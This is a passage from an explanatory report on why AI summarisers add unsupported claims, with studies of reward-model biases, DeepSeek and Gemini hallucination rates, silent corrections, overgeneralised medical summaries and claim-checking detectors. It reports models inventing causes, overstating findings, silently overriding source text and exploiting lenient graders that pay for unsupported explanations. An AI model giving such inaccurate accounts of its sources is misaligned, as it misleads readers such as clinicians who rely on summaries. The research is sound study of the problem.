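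A guess can raise a summary's score if the scoring method rewards something other than faithfulness. ROUGE, long the most popular automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. If the human-written summary includes "2016", a model that guesses "2016" scores higher. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues checked, ROUGE scores correlated only weakly with human judgements of faithfulness (0.16 to 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

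Human graders can create the same incentive if they like explanations and don't always check them. Suppose an added explanation earns b points when the grader fails to notice that it is unsupported, and costs c points when the grader does notice, which happens with probability q. Adding it pays if

(1 − q)b > qc, or q < b/(b + c)

If the penalty for an unsupported explanation that graders catch is three times the gain from one they miss, adding such explanations raises a model's average score as long as graders catch fewer than one in four. A grader who has only skimmed the source could easily catch fewer than that.

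### What raters prefer

This calculation assumes that raters like explanations. Their preferences affect the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of later training. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A preference for long or confident text can come from the raters or the reward model.

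The evidence is strongest for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues that found a positive correlation between length and preference in a large collection of human comparisons. It also cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that this kind of training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. So even if raters only slightly favour longer answers, the trained model may write much longer ones.

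Some of that preference is reasonable, because longer answers can contain more of what people need. In 2025, Bu and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the link between length and reward. The reward models became worse at predicting people's choices overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also lists reward models' preferences for overconfident answers and for "hallucinated supporting details". The preference for invented details is the most relevant to added explanations, since an invented cause can make a summary look better supported. Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user. Human raters share this bias, and whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer they choose. If a user asks for a summary of "the notice about the faulty update", a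 summary that repeats the claim that the update was faulty may therefore be rated higher than one that corrects it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's. To test length, jargon and structure, the researchers took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. They altered answers to have more of one feature and checked how often people and reward models preferred the altered version. The mismatch was about 15% for structure but over 50% for jargon. A test of vagueness also found a mismatch of over 50%. In one example, a reward model chose an answer with many broad claims but few specifics.

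These results suggest that human preferences may not fully explain why models add things. Reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled answers far more than people did, so a language model could learn to make sweeping statements even if human raters did not prefer them. LLM judges had a similar bias, and differed most from people on length and vagueness. Developers who replace human raters with LLM judges may therefore increase this bias.

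None of these experiments tested whether raters prefer a summary with an invented cause to the same summary without one. A preference for length might help explain why a model adds "leaving patients frustrated", but it is unlikely to explain "faulty", which adds only one word. A preference for confident text fits "faulty" better, because the alternative, "after an update, though the cause is unknown", sounds less certain.

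There is some evidence that later training makes models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts comparing GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

In some research, training on preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters may be good at catching such errors because they already know the claims are false. To catch an invented cause in a summary, they would have to check the source.

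### Helpful additions from stored knowledge

Models sometimes add true details that the reader may welcome. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, seems to do this often. Unlike its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Vectara, which sells software for searching and summarising documents, compared the two models in a blog post, *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. Both summarised the same articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's.

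The size of the gap depends on the detector. Vectara also scored the summaries with three pairs of LLM judges, which put R1's rate at 3.1% to 4.4% and V3's at 2.0% to 3.0%. R1 did worse every time, but its rate was about one and a half times V3's, compared with nearly four times under HHEM. HHEM scores run from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent), and the median was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so their typical summaries were about equally faithful. R1's scores varied much more, and Vectara suspected that many of its summaries were borderline cases.

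In a second post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. It put R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write a concise summary using it. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%, rather than rising towards R1's. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

If the additions had come from the reasoning, V3 should have copied some of them. The test isn't conclusive, both because V3 may have made little use of the reasoning and because a request for a concise summary may discourage additions. Results for two OpenAI models are also inconclusive. HHEM found a higher hallucination rate for the reasoning model o1 than for GPT-4o (2.4% against 1.5%), but all three pairs of LLM judges found a lower rate for o1.

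Vectara then looked at what R1 added. Given a two-sentence article about *Weekly Idol* and its hosts, R1 called the programme a "South Korean" television show, which is true but was not in the article. It also called the film *Rio* "animated", and identified a disease as COVID-19 from an article that gave only a date and worldwide case numbers. In a story about plants that police had found in "an elaborate grow house", it changed "plants" to "cannabis".

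To check the detector, Vectara chose 50 articles at random from those where HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people reviewed the summaries. They counted information missing from the source as benign if a reader would accept or welcome it based on general knowledge, common sense or logic.

| Human verdict | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, out of 50 | 46 | 19 |
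| Benign | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, and 26 of these were benign. So in this sample, R1 produced only slightly more summaries with additions that readers would object to. The sample can't be used to estimate how often either model hallucinates in general, because Vectara selected articles on which its detector's verdicts differed. Vectara acknowledges that this selection may have inflated R1's share of benign additions.

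Vectara also compared detectors on these summaries. An LLM judge that was asked only whether a summary contained hallucinations agreed with the human reviewers on 14% of R1's summaries and 63% of V3's. HHEM agreed with them on 88% and 70%, respectively. Vectara concluded that HHEM was better than an LLM judge at catching benign additions, and recommended it.

Vectara has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the test is weak evidence for it. The reviewers marked 46 of R1's 50 summaries as hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every summary would have agreed with them 92% of the time, more often than HHEM did. But the test does suggest that the plain LLM judge missed nearly all of R1's additions, since its score of 14% was close to the 8% that a detector would have got by flagging nothing. If developers use such a judge to grade summaries during training, a model will lose little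 by adding things.

Vectara hypothesizes that R1 "overhelps" by adding information that seems relevant, perhaps because of how DeepSeek trained it. Vectara has not tested this hypothesis.

The benign additions "South Korean" and "animated" come from outside knowledge, while "cannabis" is closer to a circumstantial inference from the words "grow house" and the arrest. A model can fill a gap about a well-known film with what it learned in training, but it won't have learned why one clinic's booking system failed on a Tuesday. The same tendency to be helpful would then lead it to supply a common cause of such failures.

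### When stored knowledge overrides the source

A model's stored knowledge can also replace what a source states. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, studied cases in which a model silently corrects an error in the text it is summarising. In their example, a student's work describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period, and the model's summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is true, but a teacher who relied on it would not learn of the student's mistake.

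To measure this, Li and colleagues replaced names and other specific terms in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones, using two methods. The soft method converts a name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adds a little random noise, and picks the word whose numbers are now closest, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". For the hard method, they asked GPT-4o to choose a wrong but plausible name of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein.

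Eight models then received the altered texts with the instruction "Summarize the given text." A program checked each summary for the original name and the altered one, and recorded a silent correction if only the original appeared.

Models silently corrected 1.9% to 7.7% of names after soft changes and 1.5% to 3.5% after hard ones. These rates are low partly because summaries leave out most of their source, so most names didn't appear in either form. The table therefore also shows silent corrections as a share of the names that did appear, calculated from Li and colleagues' results.

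| Model | Soft: all names | Soft: names that appeared | Hard: all names | Hard: names that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Llama 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3B | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Llama 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

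When GPT-4o mentioned a name that the researchers had changed, it silently restored the original about a third of the time for soft changes and about a tenth of the time for hard ones.

The hard method probably better reflects what happens with real errors. The soft method replaces even a name of several words with a single word, which can look odd in its sentence. A model may then work out the original from the rest of the passage, as a reader does with a misprint, without drawing much on stored knowledge.

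Li and colleagues conclude that larger models make more silent corrections, presumably because they have more knowledge to correct from. After soft changes, the share of silent corrections among the names that appeared rises from 6% for the smallest Llama model to 20% for the largest, which supports this conclusion. After hard changes, the share rises only from 5% to 6%. They also describe reasoning models as more resistant, but o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest rate under both methods.

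After soft changes, GPT-4o silently corrected names more often when they came early in the text, in large part because summaries mention early names more often. It corrected 11.8% of the names in the first quarter and 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Among names that appeared in the summary, the shares were 41% and 21%.

Names central to a text's subject had the highest rate of silent correction. GPT-4o corrected 20.5% of them after soft changes and 7.0% after hard ones. Summaries are most likely to mention these names, and readers are most likely to rely on them.

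Silent corrections contradict the source, so they are not strictly speculation, but they show that a model's stored knowledge can override even a clear answer in the source. When the source gives no answer, as with the cause of the clinic's outage, nothing in the text contradicts that knowledge.

Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge. This prompt cut silent corrections of soft changes by about half for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. So these models could often keep to the altered text, but a plain request for a summary did not make them do so.

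## How often does it happen, and in what kinds of text?

Few studies count speculation separately. Most count all unfaithful statements together, from swapped names to invented motives, and only some sort the errors by type. To work out how often models speculate, a reader needs both the overall error rate and the share of errors that are speculation.

### General summaries

Vectara, which compared the two DeepSeek models, also runs a public leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries are unfaithful. The best models had ended up with similar scores, so in late 2025 the company replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. They cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport, and the longest are about 32,000 tokens. Roughly half are hard to follow, such as a technical manual page on how an electronic device starts up. The collection is private,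 which makes it harder for developers to train on it.

Each model gets one article at a time, with a prompt that asks for a concise summary no longer than a fifth of the original. The prompt includes the rules "Do not infer" and "Do not use your internal knowledge". HHEM, Vectara's detector, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards the rate, so a model could improve its rank by refusing difficult articles. For this reason, the leaderboard also lists the share of articles that each model summarised.

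At launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro, which is far better at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with article length. These results are about a year old, and the developers have since released newer models.

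With so many articles, chance has little effect on the results. The margin of error on Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% is about 0.8 percentage points either way. Mistakes by HHEM, the detector that automatically scores the summaries, could affect the results much more. Vectara's researchers discuss the limits of such detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which introduces a second leaderboard based on an LLM judge.

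The leaderboard can't show how much of the problem is speculation, because HHEM gives each summary a single score. A summary that blamed the clinic's outage on a faulty update would count the same as one that wrongly said the outage happened on Wednesday. In a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's summaries, most of the unfaithful ones contained additions that human reviewers considered benign, but nobody has shown that this holds for other models. The rates also depend on the prompt. The tested models were told not to infer anything, and someone who simply asks for a summary may get more guesses.

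### Questions about news and court documents

Hagar and colleagues tested what would happen if reporters used these tools to research a story. Their TikTok collection contained 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five queries, from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a detailed one about particular court cases. In July 2025 they put each query to Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM once each with 10, 100 and 300 documents, which gave 15 responses per tool. They tested ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August. It accepted at most 100 documents per project, so they skipped the 300-document run and got 10 responses.

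Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15) and 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper reports inconsistent response counts for the latter two. The methods section lists 10 responses for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, but the results section reports hallucinations in 6 of 15 responses for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini.

Other numbers in the paper suggest that the results section swapped the two tools. Bad responses contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM. If Gemini had six bad responses and ChatGPT four, the total is

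6 × 4 + 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 36

Hagar and colleagues classed five hallucinations as "alarming", their most serious grade, and put these at 14% of the total, which matches a total of 36. If the tools were swapped, the total would be 31 and the five would make up 16%.

Most of these errors were interpretive. The researchers used an existing list of error types, such as wrong numbers and dates, but almost everything they found ended up under "miscellaneous". Rereading those cases, they noticed two main patterns, unsupported descriptions of a document or its audience and attribution drift. There were also several fabricated quotations and one wrongly expanded acronym. The paper doesn't give a count for each pattern, so the exact share of interpretive errors is unknown.

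The study is better evidence about the kinds of error than about their frequency. One author did all the annotation. The 40 responses were also not independent, because ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated on the query about particular court cases however many documents they had, and that query accounts for five of those two tools' ten bad responses. NotebookLM's lead could also be luck. If the three tools were equally reliable, it would still have had two or fewer of the 12 bad responses about 7% of the time.

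Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to the citations it attaches to its answers. This is plausible, since a tool that has to cite a passage may stay closer to it. But the tools also use different models and search their documents differently, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. ChatGPT also cited a document for its unfounded claim about American retaliation, so a citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim.

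Research published by the BBC in 2025 found misrepresentations in 15% of news summaries from GPT models, 17% from Perplexity, 27% from Copilot and 34% from Gemini, according to Peters and Chin-Yee. These figures cover all kinds of misrepresentation, so the rates for speculation alone could be much lower.

### Research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee looked only for overgeneralisation. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The abstracts came from four leading medical journals and four leading general science journals. They labelled the conclusions of every original and every summary as "restricted" or "generalised".

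A text counted as generalised if at least one of its result claims met any of three conditions:

- It was a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no word such as "many" or "75%" to limit it. For example, one abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer "among adults with obesity". DeepSeek's summary made the surgery itself the subject, in the present tense: "bariatric surgery is associated" with less cancer.
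- It was in the present tense, which suggests that a result holds now and not only for the people in the study. One abstract reported that coffee with caffeine "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
- It recommended something. One abstract reported results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for certain patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

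Two people did the labelling. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, labelled 100 of them and mostly agreed.

All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts, so these abstracts give the fairest comparison. The table shows how many texts out of 100 had a generalised conclusion. Some models received three versions of the prompt: a plain request, one with an instruction to work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

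| Text | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | | |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

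When given a plain request, every model except Claude 2 generalised more often than the abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, which is true of the LLaMA and Claude models in the table. The GPT models got worse up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the table can't show whether the trend continued.

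Surprisingly, five of the six models given the "no inaccuracies" prompt generalised more often than with a plain request, and DeepSeek's count almost doubled. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't help it, though they stress that this is untested. That explanation is less convincing because the step-by-step prompt, which didn't mention accuracy, also raised DeepSeek's count, from 46 to 68, although its effect across all the models was not statistically significant. Alternatively, the longer prompts may have led to longer summaries, which have more chances to include a generalised claim. One such claim is enough to mark a whole summary as generalised, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for length. The study also tested only one wording of the accuracy request, and another might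 work better.

The frequency of generalised conclusions also depends on temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses when it selects each token. At temperature 0, the lowest setting, the odds of such a conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

It is less clear how serious these overgeneralisations are. For the four older models, the researchers also counted each type of change across all 200 abstracts. In every combination of model and prompt, exactly as many summaries went from restricted to generalised as went from the past tense to the present. This follows largely from the definitions, because a generic is always in the present tense and a recommendation usually is, so the headline figure is close to a count of summaries that put a result in the present tense. Many readers would hardly notice the difference between coffee that "did not" and coffee that "does not" cause extra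 heartbeats.

Other changes matter more. One abstract reported that, among patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations, but omitted the 90-day period and the fact that the patients had osteoarthritis. A surgeon might apply that claim to patients the trial did not include. Changes from a description to a recommendation, which could affect treatment most directly, were rare, appearing in 0.5% to 5% of summaries by the older models.

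People who write about science also exaggerate, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with experts. They used 100 clinical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for the experts' summaries.

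Odds 4.85 times as high don't mean that the models generalised 4.85 times as often. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so they grow quickly when the feature is common. For LLaMA 3.3, the calculated odds were about 39 times those of the abstracts, although the table lists 89 generalised summaries and 20 generalised abstracts, about four and a half times as many. The experts were also writing for other experts. A model would probably compare better with a university press office, which has a reason to promote its research.

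### Clinical notes

Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study such summaries. The lowest figure matches the result of Asgari and colleagues, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of the team's note-writing system and marked 1.47% of them, or about 190, as hallucinated. They judged 44% of these serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

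Part of that wide range comes from different rules about inference. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software, applied two such rules to the same notes. A model turned 100 doctor-patient conversations into SOAP notes, which record the patient's account, the findings, the doctor's assessment and the plan. An LLM judge then checked every claim in the notes.

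The judge first rejected any claim not directly stated in the conversation, much as *AgenticSum* requires, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. A second version accepted paraphrases, alternative drug names, standard phrases such as "in no acute distress", and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It could also look up terms in medical reference databases. It still had to reject a drug, dose or test that the conversation didn't mention, and a diagnosis that the symptoms didn't suggest. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

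In one of the paper's examples, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals, wakes at night in pain, and has taken ibuprofen daily on an empty stomach for six months. The doctor never names a disease, but the note gives peptic ulcer as a working diagnosis. The literal judge would call this a hallucination, and the lenient judge would accept it. The diagnosis is a circumstantial inference, because the symptoms make an ulcer likely but acid reflux could explain many of them.

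The lenient rule removed about three quarters of the flagged claims, but not all of those were inferred diagnoses. An unknown number were only paraphrases or brand names, and some others had support in a different part of the conversation, which the literal judge didn't check. The lenient judge was also told to label a claim "hallucinated" only as a last resort, which was bound to lower the rate. The match with the human annotators doesn't prove that the judge was right, because two checkers can flag a similar number of claims without flagging the same ones.

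Vachhani and colleagues argue that a literal rule penalizes the reasoning that makes a clinical note useful. Their argument is reasonable for paraphrases and drug names, but inferred diagnoses are harder to defend. The assessment section is supposed to contain the doctor's opinion, so another doctor who reads "likely peptic ulcer" there will assume that a colleague reached that view after examining the patient. That assumption is false if the model added the diagnosis and the first doctor signed the note without noticing.

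*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a case in which a patient comes in with a cough and, after some questions, the doctor diagnoses diabetes insipidus, a disorder that causes heavy urination. The model's summary adds that the cough is "likely a secondary symptom" of an underlying condition, although the doctor never connected the two. The paper describes the inference as clinically plausible, so a lenient judge might accept it, but a clinician who believed it could stop looking for a separate lung problem.

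The best count of speculation as a share of all errors comes from psychiatry. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 63 notes from a German hospital in plain, sympathetic language for patients (*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*). They instructed the model to include only information explicitly stated in the note. Three psychiatrists then compared the originals with the new versions and counted the errors in 20 randomly chosen notes.

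| Type of error | Errors | Notes affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 55 (41%) | 19 |
| Added emotion | 13 (10%) | 7 |
| Misread psychiatric term | 14 (10%) | 12 |
| Misread symptom | 15 (11%) | 9 |
| Action or trait given to the wrong person | 10 (7%) | 8 |
| Abbreviation or term wrongly expanded | 12 (9%) | 10 |
| Misleading sentence structure | 15 (11%) | 11 |

One original note recorded that the patient's doctor was going on holiday. The new version added that this "may impact their ongoing care", which the psychiatrists counted as speculation despite the hedge. The same note recorded that the patient had forgotten an appointment and apologised, and in the new version the patient "expressed regret". If added emotion counts as speculation about what people felt, speculation made up about half of all errors.

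The plain errors could be more dangerous. In one prescription, "n3" referred to the packet size, but the model wrote that the patient should take the drug three times a day. A count of errors gives this mistake the same weight as the remark about the holiday.

These figures need some caution because GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old and the psychiatrists often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and researchers often ask for at least 0.67. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues present the counts as a description of these 20 notes, not an estimate for psychiatry in general. The task also differs from summarising, because the new versions were longer than the originals. The originals averaged 88 words, many of them in clipped phrases, and the new versions averaged 122. To turn "supportive conversation" into a full, kind sentence, a model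 has to add words that aren't in the original.

Speculation seems to be less common when the model mainly has to repeat facts. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for four small models on reports of thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body for the vessel and another 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened, so at least three quarters were plain errors rather than speculation.

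Speculative causes were also rare in discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients at a Japanese hospital. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* lists 19 hallucinations, sorted into Asgari and colleagues' categories. One was a speculative cause, which the reviewers considered minor. Six were fabrications, five of them major. The remaining 12 were context errors, a category that might include some speculation.

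These studies used different models and definitions, so the type of text may not fully explain the contrast. But the contrast fits the tasks. A model summarizing a thrombectomy report only has to copy the name of the artery, whereas a model working from a psychiatrist's shorthand has much more room to guess, because the notes leave out feelings and consequences.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on summarising 100 emergency department visits. The summaries contained hallucinations and left out relevant information, but the errors had a low potential for harm on average. Some errors can still be serious when the average is low, and 44% of the hallucinated sentences in Asgari and colleagues' study were serious.

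### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The rates above are measured in different units. Asgari and colleagues' figure is a share of sentences, Vectara's is a share of summaries, and the 30% in the TikTok study is a share of responses, some of which answered several questions at once. The same text can therefore get very different rates. The clinic summary from the beginning is one sentence with five claims, two of them unsupported, so its error rate is 40% by claim and 100% by sentence or summary.

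Even careful researchers can confuse the share of responses with the share of hallucinations. Hagar and colleagues found that 23 of 36 hallucinations (64%) were moderate or alarming, but they describe the 64% as the share of responses with hallucinations that contained a moderate or alarming one. Only 12 responses contained hallucinations, and no whole number out of 12 comes to 64%.

To convert a rate per sentence into a rate per summary, we need to know how long the summaries are. Suppose each sentence has the same chance r of being unfaithful, whatever the other sentences contain. A summary with n sentences is then completely faithful with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the share of summaries with at least one unfaithful sentence is

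1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing an error, the rate Asgari and colleagues found, then 14% of 10-sentence notes would contain at least one error, compared with 26% of 20-sentence notes and 45% of 40-sentence notes. The share rises only because the notes are longer, since the model is equally reliable per sentence in all three cases.

The formula can also convert a per-summary rate into a per-sentence rate. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on Vectara's leaderboard was 13.6% per summary. If its summaries averaged 10 sentences, that would be about 1.5% per sentence, nearly the same as the rate for the clinical notes. So although the two published figures differ by a factor of nine, the models could be making errors about equally often per sentence.

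Length could also distort the leaderboard's ranking, because longer summaries have more chances to contain an error. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though. If both models had the same error rate per sentence, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would have to be more than four times as long to produce that gap.

Errors also tend to cluster, which the formula doesn't account for. In the TikTok study, a bad response from Gemini contained four hallucinations on average. In 100 clinical notes of 20 sentences each, a rate of 1.47% would mean about 29 unfaithful sentences, but the share of notes affected would depend on how those sentences were distributed.

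| Distribution of the 29 sentences | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in a note | 29% |
| At random | 26% |
| An average of 1.5 in each affected note, as with ChatGPT's responses | 20% |
| An average of 4 in each affected note, as with Gemini's responses | 7% |

The rate per sentence is the same in all four cases, but a hospital that had to correct every affected note would much prefer the last one.

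For answers with citations, the rate of support also depends on whether an auditor counts the sentences without citations. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, eight of them have citations, and the cited documents support six of those eight. The auditor could report that 75% of the cited sentences have support, or that 60% of all the sentences do. The second figure is lower because uncited sentences count as failures, even if one of the documents supports them.

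With enough detail about length and clustering, a reader could convert between most of these units, but not between different rules about what counts as an error. The two judges in Vachhani and colleagues' study checked the same 100 notes claim by claim, and one found almost four times as many hallucinations as the other.

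## How can software flag unsupported sentences?

Software produced some of the error rates above, because people need a long time to compare thousands of summaries with their sources. A detector takes a model's text, usually with the source, and returns a score, a verdict or a set of marked words. The clinic summary is a useful test of the different designs because its one sentence combines three sound claims with a plausible guess ("faulty") and a baseless one ("leaving patients frustrated").

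### Claim checking

The main method splits a text into claims and checks each one. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses a language model to extract the claims from one sentence at a time. The model also receives up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so that it can replace a pronoun with what it refers to, such as "the booking system". A search engine then looks for evidence on the web, and another model checks whether the evidence supports every part of the claim. This measures factuality because the evidence comes from the web. A detector for unfaithful summaries can work the same way but search only the source.

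An entailment model can make the final decision cheaply. It reads a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim. The software divides a long source into passages, scores each claim against every passage and keeps the claim's highest score, since one good passage is enough. It then combines the claims' scores, for example by averaging them:

summary score = average over claims of (highest entailment probability over passages)

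Invented scores for the clinic summary show how much this last step matters.

| Claim | Highest score |
|---|---|
| The booking system was down on Tuesday | 0.99 |
| It was down for two and a half hours | 0.90 |
| An update came before the outage | 0.95 |
| The update was faulty | 0.30 |
| Patients were frustrated | 0.05 |

The average score is 0.64 and the lowest is 0.05. With a pass mark of 0.5, the summary passes on its average, because the sound claims make up for the guesses, but fails on its lowest score. *Faithful by Design* (2026), an evaluation of clinical trial summaries, reports the share of sentences that score above 0.5. The same measure, applied to claims instead of sentences, would give the clinic summary 60%.

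Judging a sentence by its lowest-scoring claim catches a single bad claim, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose a checker correctly passes 95% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent. A faithful sentence passes 86% of the time if the software splits it into three claims, but only 57% of the time if there are eleven. Real methods differ by about this much. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues found that an older method, FActScore, produced about 11 claims per sentence, while Song and colleagues' prompt produced fewer than three.

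A checker can also wrongly flag a supported claim because it never processed the passage that supports it. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran one entailment model on 2,000 summaries, about half of which contained errors deliberately inserted using ChatGPT. They measured its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful summary a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

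The model's AUROC was 0.567 when it was given 800 characters of each source, about a quarter of a typical document. It rose to 0.629 with 1,600 characters but fell to 0.577 with 3,200, which was more text than the model was designed to handle. Dividing the whole source into passages and averaging the scores of the summary's sentences worked best, at 0.683. Using the lowest sentence score instead gave 0.633, perhaps because a single mistaken low score can make a faithful summary look unsupported. Using passages required about twenty times as many checks, so a laptop that had scored four summaries a second would need about five seconds per summary.

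### What splitting can hide

Splitting a sentence into claims can separate a cause from its hedge. Suppose a summary includes the sentence "A faulty update may have caused the outage." An extractor might return "There was an outage" and "The update was faulty". This drops the word "may", so the checker will reject a claim that the summary made less firmly.

Software can also make the opposite mistake and pass a speculative sentence. An extractor might split "The system went down because the supplier installed an update" into "The system went down" and "The supplier installed an update". The clinic's notice supports both claims, so the sentence passes, even though the notice doesn't support the word "because". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites earlier findings that aggressive splitting can remove context and add noise.

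Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by making the model reason about a sentence before splitting it. The model checks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable, rewrites it to make sense on its own, and lists the relations between its parts, such as cause, time, negation and who said what. It then writes the claims, with instructions to preserve those relations. The researchers trained a small model to do this by rewarding it when its claims led the checker to the right verdict and when they kept necessary qualifiers.

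Their method averaged 71.8% across six tests, against 69.8% for Song and colleagues' prompt on an untrained model of the same size. These scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported text. The gain is small, and the tests covered factual errors in general, so they don't show how much the method helps detect added causes.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep the context attached to the claim but score it separately. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers for details such as time, cause and provenance. The clinic summary might become:

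- booking system – was down for – two and a half hours (*day:* Tuesday; *after:* a faulty update)
- patients – were – frustrated

The checker examines each fact as a whole and marks the part that lacks support. Each core statement and each qualifier counts as one unit, so the clinic summary has four units, two of them supported, and scores 50%. If one unsupported qualifier made the whole fact count as unsupported, the score would be zero. The marks also show an editor that the problem with the first fact is the update, not the duration.

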